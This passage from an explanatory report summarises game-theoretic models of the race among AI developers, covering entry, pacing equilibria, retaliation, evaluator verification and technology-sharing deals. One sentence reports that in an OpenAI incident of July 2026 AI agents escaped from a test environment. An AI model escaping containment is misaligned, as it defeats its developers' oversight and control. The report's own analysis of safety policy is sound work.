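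The common rule is also close to a complete halt. It maximizes the labs' own payoffs and ignores what customers lose by waiting and what the public would lose in a catastrophe. If a government allowed a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would have the labs spend 7.7% of their computing power on capabilities. Takeoff would last 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, which is much lower than 75% but still far above 6%.

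Despite these limits, the model shows that a race doesn't require a winner-takes-all prize. In Gan's main scenario, a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning by less than 2 percentage points, yet the labs race at full speed. The evidence that pioneers often fail is therefore little reason to expect less racing. Developers may race for a modest improvement in their odds, or because they overestimate the improvement.

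### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published all their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Publication would also solve the problem of ignored harm. Each lab's research would move all three labs forward together, a third as far as if all three had done the same research. The lab would get a third of the time saved and add a third of the danger, so it would weigh the two in the same proportion as the common rule does.

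This is an ideal case. If labs published after four months, a lab could still build a four-month lead, and by Gan's formula that would give it a 40% chance of the prize instead of 33%. Labs could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read what they published. Releasing a model's weights isn't the same as publishing the research behind it, so today's open-weight models aren't a test of the idea. The theoretical model also covers only the danger from misalignment, not from people who would use published research to do harm.

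A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the rule's pace, the others cut the share of their computing power that they use for capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the slower lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

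Milder restraint has a similar effect. The chance of catastrophe falls to 68% if one lab spends only 10% of its computing power on capabilities, and to 52% if all three do. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to the common pace wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the pace unchanged.

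The rivals slow down a little because, with one lab almost out of the contest, each of the other two already has nearly an even chance of winning and gains slightly less from a further lead. With three labs, a small act of restraint by one makes the others speed up if the prize is less than three times the value of each lab's ordinary business, and slow down if it is more. In Gan's main scenario the prize is exactly three times that value, so a lab considering whether to set an example couldn't tell from this model whether its rivals would follow.

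## What does another entrant do to the risk?

Gan's three labs are in the race from the start, but the real field grew one company at a time. Several founders said they were entering to make AI safer. Whether a newcomer can do that depends largely on how the companies already racing respond.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI, the only one that matters in the model. A team with a capability lead of 1 could therefore take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

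A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. In the running example, losing is 200 points worse for a developer than winning, and catastrophe is 1,000 points worse, so e is 0.2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, suggests that firms may mind losing less if the first-mover advantage is weak, or if a disaster threatens the wider economy they care about.

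Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and A leads B by Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to B, because that is the chance that B's AI would work. Letting A win is worth (1 − e)s. B is content to lose if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ / e

A therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. If A took any more care, B would overtake it. With e at 0.2 and a lead of 0.1, A's safety level is 0.5, so half of such races end in disaster. With a lead of 0.2, A could take every precaution. If B thought losing was as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.1 would allow A a safety level of only 0.1.

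Only the gap between the top two teams matters here, so an entrant's effect depends on its capability relative to theirs. An entrant behind B changes nothing. One that arrives 0.05 behind A cuts A's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. One that arrives 0.15 ahead of A takes the lead and chooses a safety of 0.75, so everyone is safer than before. On average, though, the lead shrinks as more teams enter. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, the expected gap between the best two is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five.

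### Is it better not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability, and when they know no team's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas with μ at 2, which means the difference in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team gives up to be fully safe.

| Enmity | Teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
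|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their positions in the race. A team that knows its rival is close can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without that knowledge, it must allow for all the cases in which the same cut would make no difference.

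Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the table has an exception. With low enmity and private information, the risk falls from 12% to 10% as the field grows from two teams to five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The exception depends on capability mattering enough. If μ were 1 instead of 2, going from two teams to five would raise the risk from 44% to 54%.

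The percentages are useful only for comparison, because the model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that no team can stay out. But the result about information is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can also undermine the trust an agreement needs. Secrecy and trust may be compatible if an inspector can confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without publishing how capable its models are.

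### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the model above, precautions slow a team down, but teams have no budget to divide. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to split between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to end in "doom". In its model, when more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

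A simple example with the running example's payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose n firms have equal budgets, and each firm's chance of being first is its share of all the spending on speed. A firm that spends its whole budget on speed runs a 20% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and the risk falls in proportion to the share it spends on safety. Each firm moves money into speed until the better chance of winning is worth no more than the extra danger. The resulting risk is:

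q = 200a / (200a + 1000), where a = (n − 1)/n

If winning is worth 200 more than losing and 1,000 more than catastrophe, the risk is 9.1% with two firms, 11.8% with three and 13.8% with five.

Reaching AGI first is worth 100 − 1000q on average. With two firms that is about 9, so the winner can expect to gain. With three it is about −18, so even the winner can expect to lose, but all three still race. A firm would get −135 on average if it stayed in and −173 if it dropped out, even though the other two would then slow down a little. As in the "suicide region" of the last section, firms race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, as Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026).

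Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "critical market size" for the point at which success becomes a bad bet. In the example, it lies between two and three firms, but that depends on the payoffs. If losing carried no penalty, no number of firms would push the risk past 10%. The result could explain why some chief executives warn about AGI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

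Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety depends on whether the market is above the critical size. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm has more to spend on precautions, but above the critical size they make it more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore delay AGI and still make it riskier when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

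UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In the two-firm example, each firm spends about 45% of its budget on speed. If one commits to 25%, the other cuts its share to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 9.1% to 6.2%, and both firms are better off. This result is more encouraging than Gan's model, in which rivals might respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up.

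### A public project that puts safety first

One policy that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider is "cautious public entry", in which a government sponsors an AI project designed to put safety before speed. They find that it can help in some circumstances by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

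The table adds a public project to the two-firm example. The project has the same budget as each firm and spends a fixed share of it on speed, whatever the firms do.

| Competitors | Share each private firm spends on speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 45% | 9.1% |
| Three private firms | 59% | 11.8% |
| Two firms and a public project that spends 20% on speed | 49% | 8.8% |
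| The same, but firms lose nothing if the project wins | 42% | 7.6% |
| Two firms and a public project that spends 40% on speed | 54% | 10.0% |

Adding a cautious project to a race between two firms barely reduces the risk, because the firms speed up to meet the new competition. Replacing a third firm with the project helps much more, cutting the risk from 11.8% to 8.8%. The firms slow down only when they don't mind losing to the project, perhaps because it would let everyone use what it built. If the project spends more than about 27% of its budget on speed, the world is safer without it, even though it is still much more careful than either firm.

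### Why a cautious player may not stay cautious

A year earlier, Polborn, one of the same economists, had reached a different conclusion about the number of players in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Every player has a working version, so the player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk.

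A player whose restrictions are tighter than the loosest player's gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens them to match. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all settle on the same level of restriction, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others. Whether a level can last depends only on the player who most wants to win.

Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe, p, satisfies

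p / (1 − p) = απ(N − 1) / (N² + Nπ)

where N is the number of players and π is the keenest player's gain from winning, as a fraction of its loss from catastrophe. Both are measured from the payoff of losing safely, so π is 200/800, or 0.25, in the running example. The last quantity, α, is how decisive an advantage in strength is. If α is 3, a technology twice as strong as its only rival wins eight times out of nine.

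A single developer would take no risk. With these values, the risk is 14.3% for two players, 13.3% for three and 10.3% for five, so a second player creates the risk and further players reduce it. With more players, loosening the restrictions slightly is less likely to turn a loser into a winner, while a catastrophe is almost as bad for each player as before. Polborn proves that the risk is highest with two players as long as the keenest doesn't value winning more than it fears catastrophe. If almost any advantage were decisive, with α at 30, the risk with two players would exceed 60%.

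These figures assume that the entrant is no keener than the players already there. A third player with a π of 0.5 would raise the risk from 14.3% to 22%. A more cautious one, with a π of 0.05, would lower it to 13.3%, but no further than one with a π of 0.25 would, because it would end up with the same restrictions as everybody else. There is also always a worse equilibrium in which nobody restricts anything, although Polborn notes that it disappears if players move in turn.

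More entrants help in this model partly because all the players are equally able, so a newcomer can't narrow anyone's lead. In Armstrong's model, a newcomer does harm by narrowing the lead. AI developers differ in ability, but if the leaders are already close together, one more strong competitor can't narrow the lead much. The next entrant may therefore matter less than the first few did.

### Who entered, and what they said

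DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit. Their announcement said that a leading research institution should be able to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interests. Altman's email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

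Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain before joining OpenAI, where he became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei now describes the aim as making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. He is describing the company's influence on the industry rather than faulting any particular rival.

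Musk was more openly critical of the companies already in the race. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In April he told an interviewer that he would create a "third option" to compete with OpenAI and Google. *Artificially incautious* points out that his company, xAI, launched its Grok model only months after he had called for the pause. Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company promised to build nothing else until it had a safe superintelligence, to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure, and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

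In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) says distrust is also a major theme of Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. He reports that, in the book, Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen thinks they sincerely believe the world would be best served if their own company won, so he takes them to be less worried about safety in general than about somebody else winning.

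Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean sincere distrust of a rival. In their two-team case, the runner-up's enmity limits how careful the leader can be, because a runner-up that dreads losing will sacrifice more safety to avoid it. Suppose a founder enters 0.1 behind the leader and thinks a rival's victory would be 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety can then be no higher than 0.125, compared with 0.5 if the founder thought it would be 20% as bad. A founder who enters out of distrust and comes a close second could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if they care a great deal about safety.

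Cowen would like the main companies, including Meta and Google, to be roughly tied for first place in a competitive market. In Armstrong's model an exact tie is the worst result, because a team with no lead would fall behind if it took any precautions. But the model leaves out how much power a single winner would have, and limiting that power is a good reason to want several companies at the front.

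### The argument over careful entrants

Amodei argues that a careful company should enter because it can change what other developers do. It can influence them through recruitment, publish safety techniques for them to adopt, and give the public detailed analyses of the risks. He also argues that staying out would either deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

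Amodei also thinks safety research needs advanced models. He writes that studying the alignment of the models available in 2023 would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, whereas current models provide plenty of useful evidence. A company at the frontier can study its own models before anyone else has access to them. But this doesn't show that another company was needed at the frontier, since outside researchers could do some of the same work if existing developers gave them access.

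Critics reply that even a careful entrant hires researchers, buys chips, raises money and gives its rivals another reason to hurry. The political scientist Dave Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is now winning the race, and is preparing to sell shares to the public based on a potential market of $30 trillion. Its success is evidence that a company can take precautions and prosper, but also that the newcomer did more than join the race, because a company in the lead sets a pace that others have to match.

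The commercial pressure affects the entrant too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company may lose market share if it does extra testing. An entrant in that position may have to choose between losing influence and behaving more like its rivals, as in Polborn's model. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But he also lists Anthropic among the companies where AI has begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI, which is one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

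In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the risk would be high even for a careful company, being more careful than the others is worth less.

The disagreement comes down to four quantities. Let r₀ be the risk without the entrant and r₁ the risk from the other companies once it has entered. Let r be the risk from the entrant's own AI and w its chance of being first. Assuming that only the first AI matters, entry makes the world safer if:

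w × r + (1 − w) × r₁ < r₀

Suppose the risk would be 15% without the entrant, and the entrant has a 30% chance of being first with an AI that carries a 10% risk. Entry lowers the total risk as long as the risk from the other developers' AI stays below about 17%. If competition pushes their risk to 20%, the total rises to 17%. If the entrant's example lowers their risk to 14%, entry reduces the total even if the entrant is sure to lose.

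Outside evaluators could gather evidence on some of these quantities by comparing the entrant's models with rivals' models of similar capability and by counting serious incidents at each company. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, though less severe.

To learn how an entrant changes its rivals, researchers would need to know which of its practices the rivals copied, and whether any of those slowed the rivals down. The *International AI Safety Report* says several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these measures work in the long term. Even the timing of adoption can mislead, because a new law or a frightening incident may prompt every company to act at once.

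Internal records of release decisions would be better evidence than founders' recollections. They could show whether rivals launched earlier because of the entrant, or used the time for more testing when the entrant delayed a launch. Investors' records could show whether the entrant's money would otherwise have gone to its competitors. If so, entry mainly divided an existing pool of investment, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. If the entrant attracted new money to AI, it also enlarged the pool.

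The risk if the entrant stays out, r₀, is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe that case. In his 2015 email, Altman assumed that AI was coming anyway. But if OpenAI and then Anthropic brought it forward by several years, their staying out would have given safety researchers those years to prepare, and r₀ was lower than the founders supposed.

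## Can rivals hold back without an outside enforcer?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask what makes it so hard.

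Developers may not need an outside enforcer if they can punish one another. In the last section's models, each developer chose its speed or its precautions only once. Real developers can adjust their choices over years, so each can punish a rival for racing by racing too.

In the prisoner's dilemma in the report's first table, each developer gets 8 if both hold back and 4 if both race, and a lone racer gets 10. If they play it repeatedly, each can hold back until the other races, then race in every later round, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A developer that races first then gains 2 once but gets 4 less in every later round, so it does no better by racing first if the chance of another round is always at least one third. In general, that chance must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where, in the notation of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, T is the payoff from racing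 alone, R the payoff when both hold back and P the payoff when both race.

The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that is going to race. For the same reason, racing in every round remains an equilibrium. The threat deters only if another round may follow. If both developers know which round is the last, nothing deters them from racing in it. Nothing then deters them in the round before, and by backward induction they race from the start.

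Every round of this simple game starts from the same position, but AI capability accumulates. A developer that races for a year keeps its lead afterwards, and a rival that responds late may never catch up.

### A race against a safety threshold

The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, introduced in the first section, shows how retaliation works when capability accumulates. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, is a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds this threshold, both firms face a hazard, the yearly rate of a disaster that would end their profits. Because the danger comes from existing capability, a pause doesn't remove it until the threshold catches up.

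Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate a and lowers its rival's at rate b, where a is larger than b. For example, suppose a is 30% a year and b is 20%, so both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and that firms discount future profits by 20% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles, meaning complete plans for both firms. In the racing profile, both always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on its position:

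- A laggard races until it catches up.
- A leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or the laggard catches up.
- Tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they start a little above it, they pause until it reaches them.

A laggard developing at full speed is therefore no proof that restraint has failed, because the pacing profile tells it to do exactly that.

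### How much danger does pacing need?

Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold, and that going any distance above it brings the same hazard. If both race, their profits grow by a − b a year but they face the hazard. If both pace, their profits grow by only g(a − b) but they face none. Pacing is at least as good for them if the hazard is at least the growth they give up:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

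In the example this is 0.5 × 10%, or 5% a year. If the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, the same formula applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

This comparison alone doesn't show that pacing is an equilibrium, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The next table shows the payoffs, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit, if each firm had to choose one speed and keep it forever.

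| Hazard per year | Both pace (each) | Both race (each) | Lone racer | Lone racer's rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | 7.7 | 33.3 | 3.6 |
| 8% | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

At 3%, both firms prefer the race, so the game is a deadlock. At 8% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt.

If the firms can see each other's capability and respond at once, a firm that breaks away at 8% no longer gets 12.5, because its rival races as soon as it falls behind. The firm that breaks away can get at most 5.6, the value of a mutual race, so it keeps pacing, which is worth 6.7. With immediate retaliation, pacing is an equilibrium whenever the firms prefer it to a mutual race. Below 5%, no threat could make permanent pacing an equilibrium, because a firm that starts level can always get at least the value of a mutual race by racing.

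Racing is still an equilibrium when the hazard is 8%, however. Suppose a leader at the threshold has a rival that will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)a in profit growth, which is 15% a year in the example. The rival's progress hurts it equally either way, so the leader slows down only if the hazard is above 15%. The cutoff for mutual restraint is lower because, when both firms slow down, each also avoids the harm from its rival's progress.

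These are the three regions in the example:

| Hazard per year | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 5% to 15% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 15% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The middle region is (1 − g)b wide, so it is wider when firms damage each other's profits more. If a were 50% and b were 40%, firms would still prefer pacing from 5%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 25%.

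Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical case from the middle region in which whether a leader should slow down until its rival catches up depends entirely on what it expects the rival to do next. If the rival then paces too, both firms are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 times its initial profit flow by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing immediately, a difference of about 1.5% that is enough to make it race.

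High danger rules out the racing profile as an equilibrium because a rival's plan to race forever is no longer credible. If the rival had a lead at the threshold, it would prefer to slow down. Racing in a dead heat would still be the best reply to a rival that was certain to race, as the 20% row of the earlier table shows. Fudenberg and Koh don't prove that the pacing profile is the only equilibrium in this region. They do put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date in every equilibrium, provided that safety advances at more than half of full speed and firms discount the future heavily enough.

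### What happens after a breach

The pacing profile is forgiving. If one firm moves ahead, the other catches up, both wait for safety if they are above the threshold, and pacing resumes. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, under which any departure leads to racing forever, can also sustain pacing in the middle region. Racing is itself an equilibrium, which makes cooperation fragile but also allows racing to serve as the punishment that supports cooperation. Real firms would do better with the forgiving profile, since under a grim trigger one false report could start a permanent race.

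Two firms that had learned to trust each other might agree on something more dangerous than pacing. When the hazard is constant and a is larger than the sum of the hazard and the discount rate, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take long turns at risky development and both gain more than they would from pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will be so profitable. The example meets the condition on a at 8%, since 8% plus 20% is less than 30%.

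### Starting too far ahead

The analysis so far assumes that the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both are already above the threshold, they give up growth during a pause while the danger continues. At a hazard of 8%, they would accept a pause of up to about 19 months for safety to catch up. If catching up took longer, both would race. The limit is about 7 months at a 6% hazard and 39 months at 14%.

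The rivals would accept a longer pause if the danger were greater, but only up to a point. When the danger is very high, they are unlikely to survive a long pause, so they gain less by waiting. In this example, no level of danger would persuade them to wait more than about four and a half years. They might wait longer if the danger fell gradually as safety caught up, instead of staying constant until the end.

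A large lead causes a different problem. Under the pacing profile, a leader at the threshold lets the laggard catch up, and with g at 0.5, a six-month lead disappears in a year. At an 8% hazard, the leader accepts this if its lead is less than about 13 months of full-speed development. With a longer lead, it would rather race forever, because the safe future it would share with its rival is too far away. This resembles the earlier deadlock, in which a leader refused an agreement that would erase its lead.

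### Why faster safety research isn't enough

If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs towards zero. At an 8% hazard, for example, the racing profile stops being an equilibrium once safety advances at more than about 73% of full speed, because racing then adds too little growth to be worth the risk.

The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety. Faster safety progress still makes racing less profitable compared with pacing, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms get ahead of safety more slowly. The slope is the number of percentage points by which the yearly hazard rises for each year's worth of full-speed development above the threshold.

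| Speed of safety, as a share of full speed | Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a slope of | Racing stops being an equilibrium above a slope of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Close to 100% | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With a slope of 2, the racing profile is an equilibrium no matter how close safety gets to full speed. Funding safety research would then make the race less deadly, but it wouldn't by itself give either firm reason to think the other was about to slow down. With a slope of 8, raising the speed of safety from 50% to 90% would stop the racing profile from being an equilibrium. A funder would need to know how quickly the danger grows to predict which of these would happen.

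Patience also helps rivals hold back when the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the high hazards they would face late in it.

### When capabilities stay hidden

Retaliation deters a firm from breaking an agreement to pace only if its rival finds out in time. When Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag of L years, a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

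In the example, a firm facing an 8% hazard gains by cheating only if it can hide its progress for more than about 26 months. At 6% the limit is about 8 months, and at 5.5% about 4 months. Transparency is therefore most valuable when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above 15%, pacing is an equilibrium for any lag before rivals notice cheating, because a firm wouldn't want to run ahead of safety even if nobody could see it. But a mutual race from a level start is also an equilibrium for any lag, even at high hazards.

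This version of the model assumes that profit and danger both begin at deployment, but in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the agents escaped from a test environment. If danger starts before release, a cheating firm bears the risk before it earns anything, so cheating is less tempting than these figures imply. However, its rival would also be in danger before it knew there was anything to respond to.

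Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. These are the outsiders to whom Amodei promised employee-like access in September, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators share evidence and their conclusions instead.

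The first results suggested that much of the lag might remain. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it.

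Rivals could retaliate without seeing the redacted evidence, as long as they learned promptly and reliably whether the company was developing faster than it had agreed to. If evaluators reported on this every six months, a breach could stay hidden for up to six months. In the example, that would be soon enough at a 6% hazard but too late at 5.5%. Both companies would also have to be open to evaluators. By admitting them, Anthropic makes its own restraint easier to check, but it doesn't learn whether OpenAI or Google is racing.

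### When stopping is permanent

A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that cannot do this. Each develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from getting further ahead, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium. Once the danger is that high, the last firm still racing would choose to stop even though its rival could no longer compete, so a firm that stops first knows the other will follow. With the payoffs used above, and no safety progress to wait for, the danger outweighs the profit once the hazard reaches 30%.

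Slow detection undermines this reasoning. With a hazard of 40%, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than five years on average to discover that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, the race ends in every equilibrium, though each firm may keep racing for a while, hoping the other will stop first.

Distrust between rivals can do more harm than slow detection. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, whatever the danger. With an average detection time of one year, every equilibrium is then a race to disaster unless each firm believes there is at least a 36% chance that its rival is rational. If each puts that chance at 80%, two rational firms race forever at most 2% of the time. Faster detection doesn't always help here, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

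These two models support different kinds of promise. If firms can restart, the threat of a renewed race gives each a reason to hold back, but each must keep checking the other. If they can't restart, a firm that stops can't punish a rival that continues, so it depends more on the rival's good sense. Amodei's proposal is closer to the first kind, since he wants to slow development and opposes stopping it.

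### More firms, and a danger nobody has measured

Both models have two firms, but the real race has more. A footnote in *Racing to Ruin* extends the argument about immediate detection to any number of firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow one by one. Pacing is more vulnerable to outsiders. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders slowed to half speed, a developer four months behind that kept going at full speed would catch up in about eight months. It might not catch up if its speed depended on copying the leaders. But if it did and then refused to pace, the leaders' restraint would no longer keep the frontier at the threshold.

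Firms must also agree about the danger. In the example, a firm that put the hazard at 3% would prefer a mutual race, so the threat of one wouldn't deter it. No one knows where the threshold is, either. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. A year or two is about as long as the firms in the example would wait at an 8% hazard, so if Lifland is right, they would probably refuse to wait, and American firms that did wait would need China to join them.

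In the model, the threshold also rises at a fixed speed that no firm can change. But firms do much of the safety research themselves, and Amodei argues that they learn a great deal from studying powerful models. Some development might therefore raise the threshold as well as the frontier. A firm might also be tempted to leave the safety research to its rival, since both would benefit from it, but the model omits this.

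Full speed can also change. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Suppose this made full speed 50% faster in the example while safety research continued at its old pace. AI developed at full speed would then outpace safety research by twice as much each year, and both cutoffs would double, from 5% and 15% to 10% and 30%. A hazard of 8% would no longer be enough to sustain pacing. Pacing could survive only if the hazard also rose or safety research sped up.

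Finally, a lead in this model earns extra profit but never ends the competition. Retaliation works because the rival can still catch up, or at least keep the cheater from pulling further ahead. If a three-month lead were enough to win outright, as Aschenbrenner's fear of falling months behind implies it might be, a firm in the example could secure it by racing in secret for six months, and its rival would find out too late to catch up.

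## Can a leader keep rivals out by sharing with them or paying them?

In the last section, rivals held back because each could start racing again. A leader might instead try to make it worthwhile for a laggard to leave the race. Suppose A would win a race 70% of the time, and competition raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 5%. With the running example's payoffs, A gets −7 and B gets −83 if both race. If B stops and A continues alone, A gets 80 and B gets −116. B's exit raises A's payoff by 87 and lowers B's by 33, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

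But if A paid 60 in advance, B could take the money and race anyway, which would give it −23 instead of −56. If A promised to pay after winning, B would have no way to collect from a rival that now dominated it. A court could enforce such a contract between companies but not between rival states, though a company that paid a competitor to leave the market would probably break competition law.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

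In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader offer rivals technology in exchange for staying out of the race. They model two states that choose in each period whether to do research. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. It can also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery by the leading state may produce transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is made worse off.

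Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the benefit of one they share. At the end of each period, the leader can share any of its discoveries that the laggard lacks.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which produces transformative AI, whereas the labs in Gan's ideal case published everything. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery before the final one and shares nothing, both states race from then on.

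This is the grim trigger from the last section. It can work without a court to enforce it because the laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to return to the race never weakens. In return for sharing, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both states avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

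### Neither too close nor too far behind

In Stafford and Trager's numerical example, research succeeds 40% of the time, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. Each state's research causes accidents that lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total, winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. States discount the future by 5% per period.

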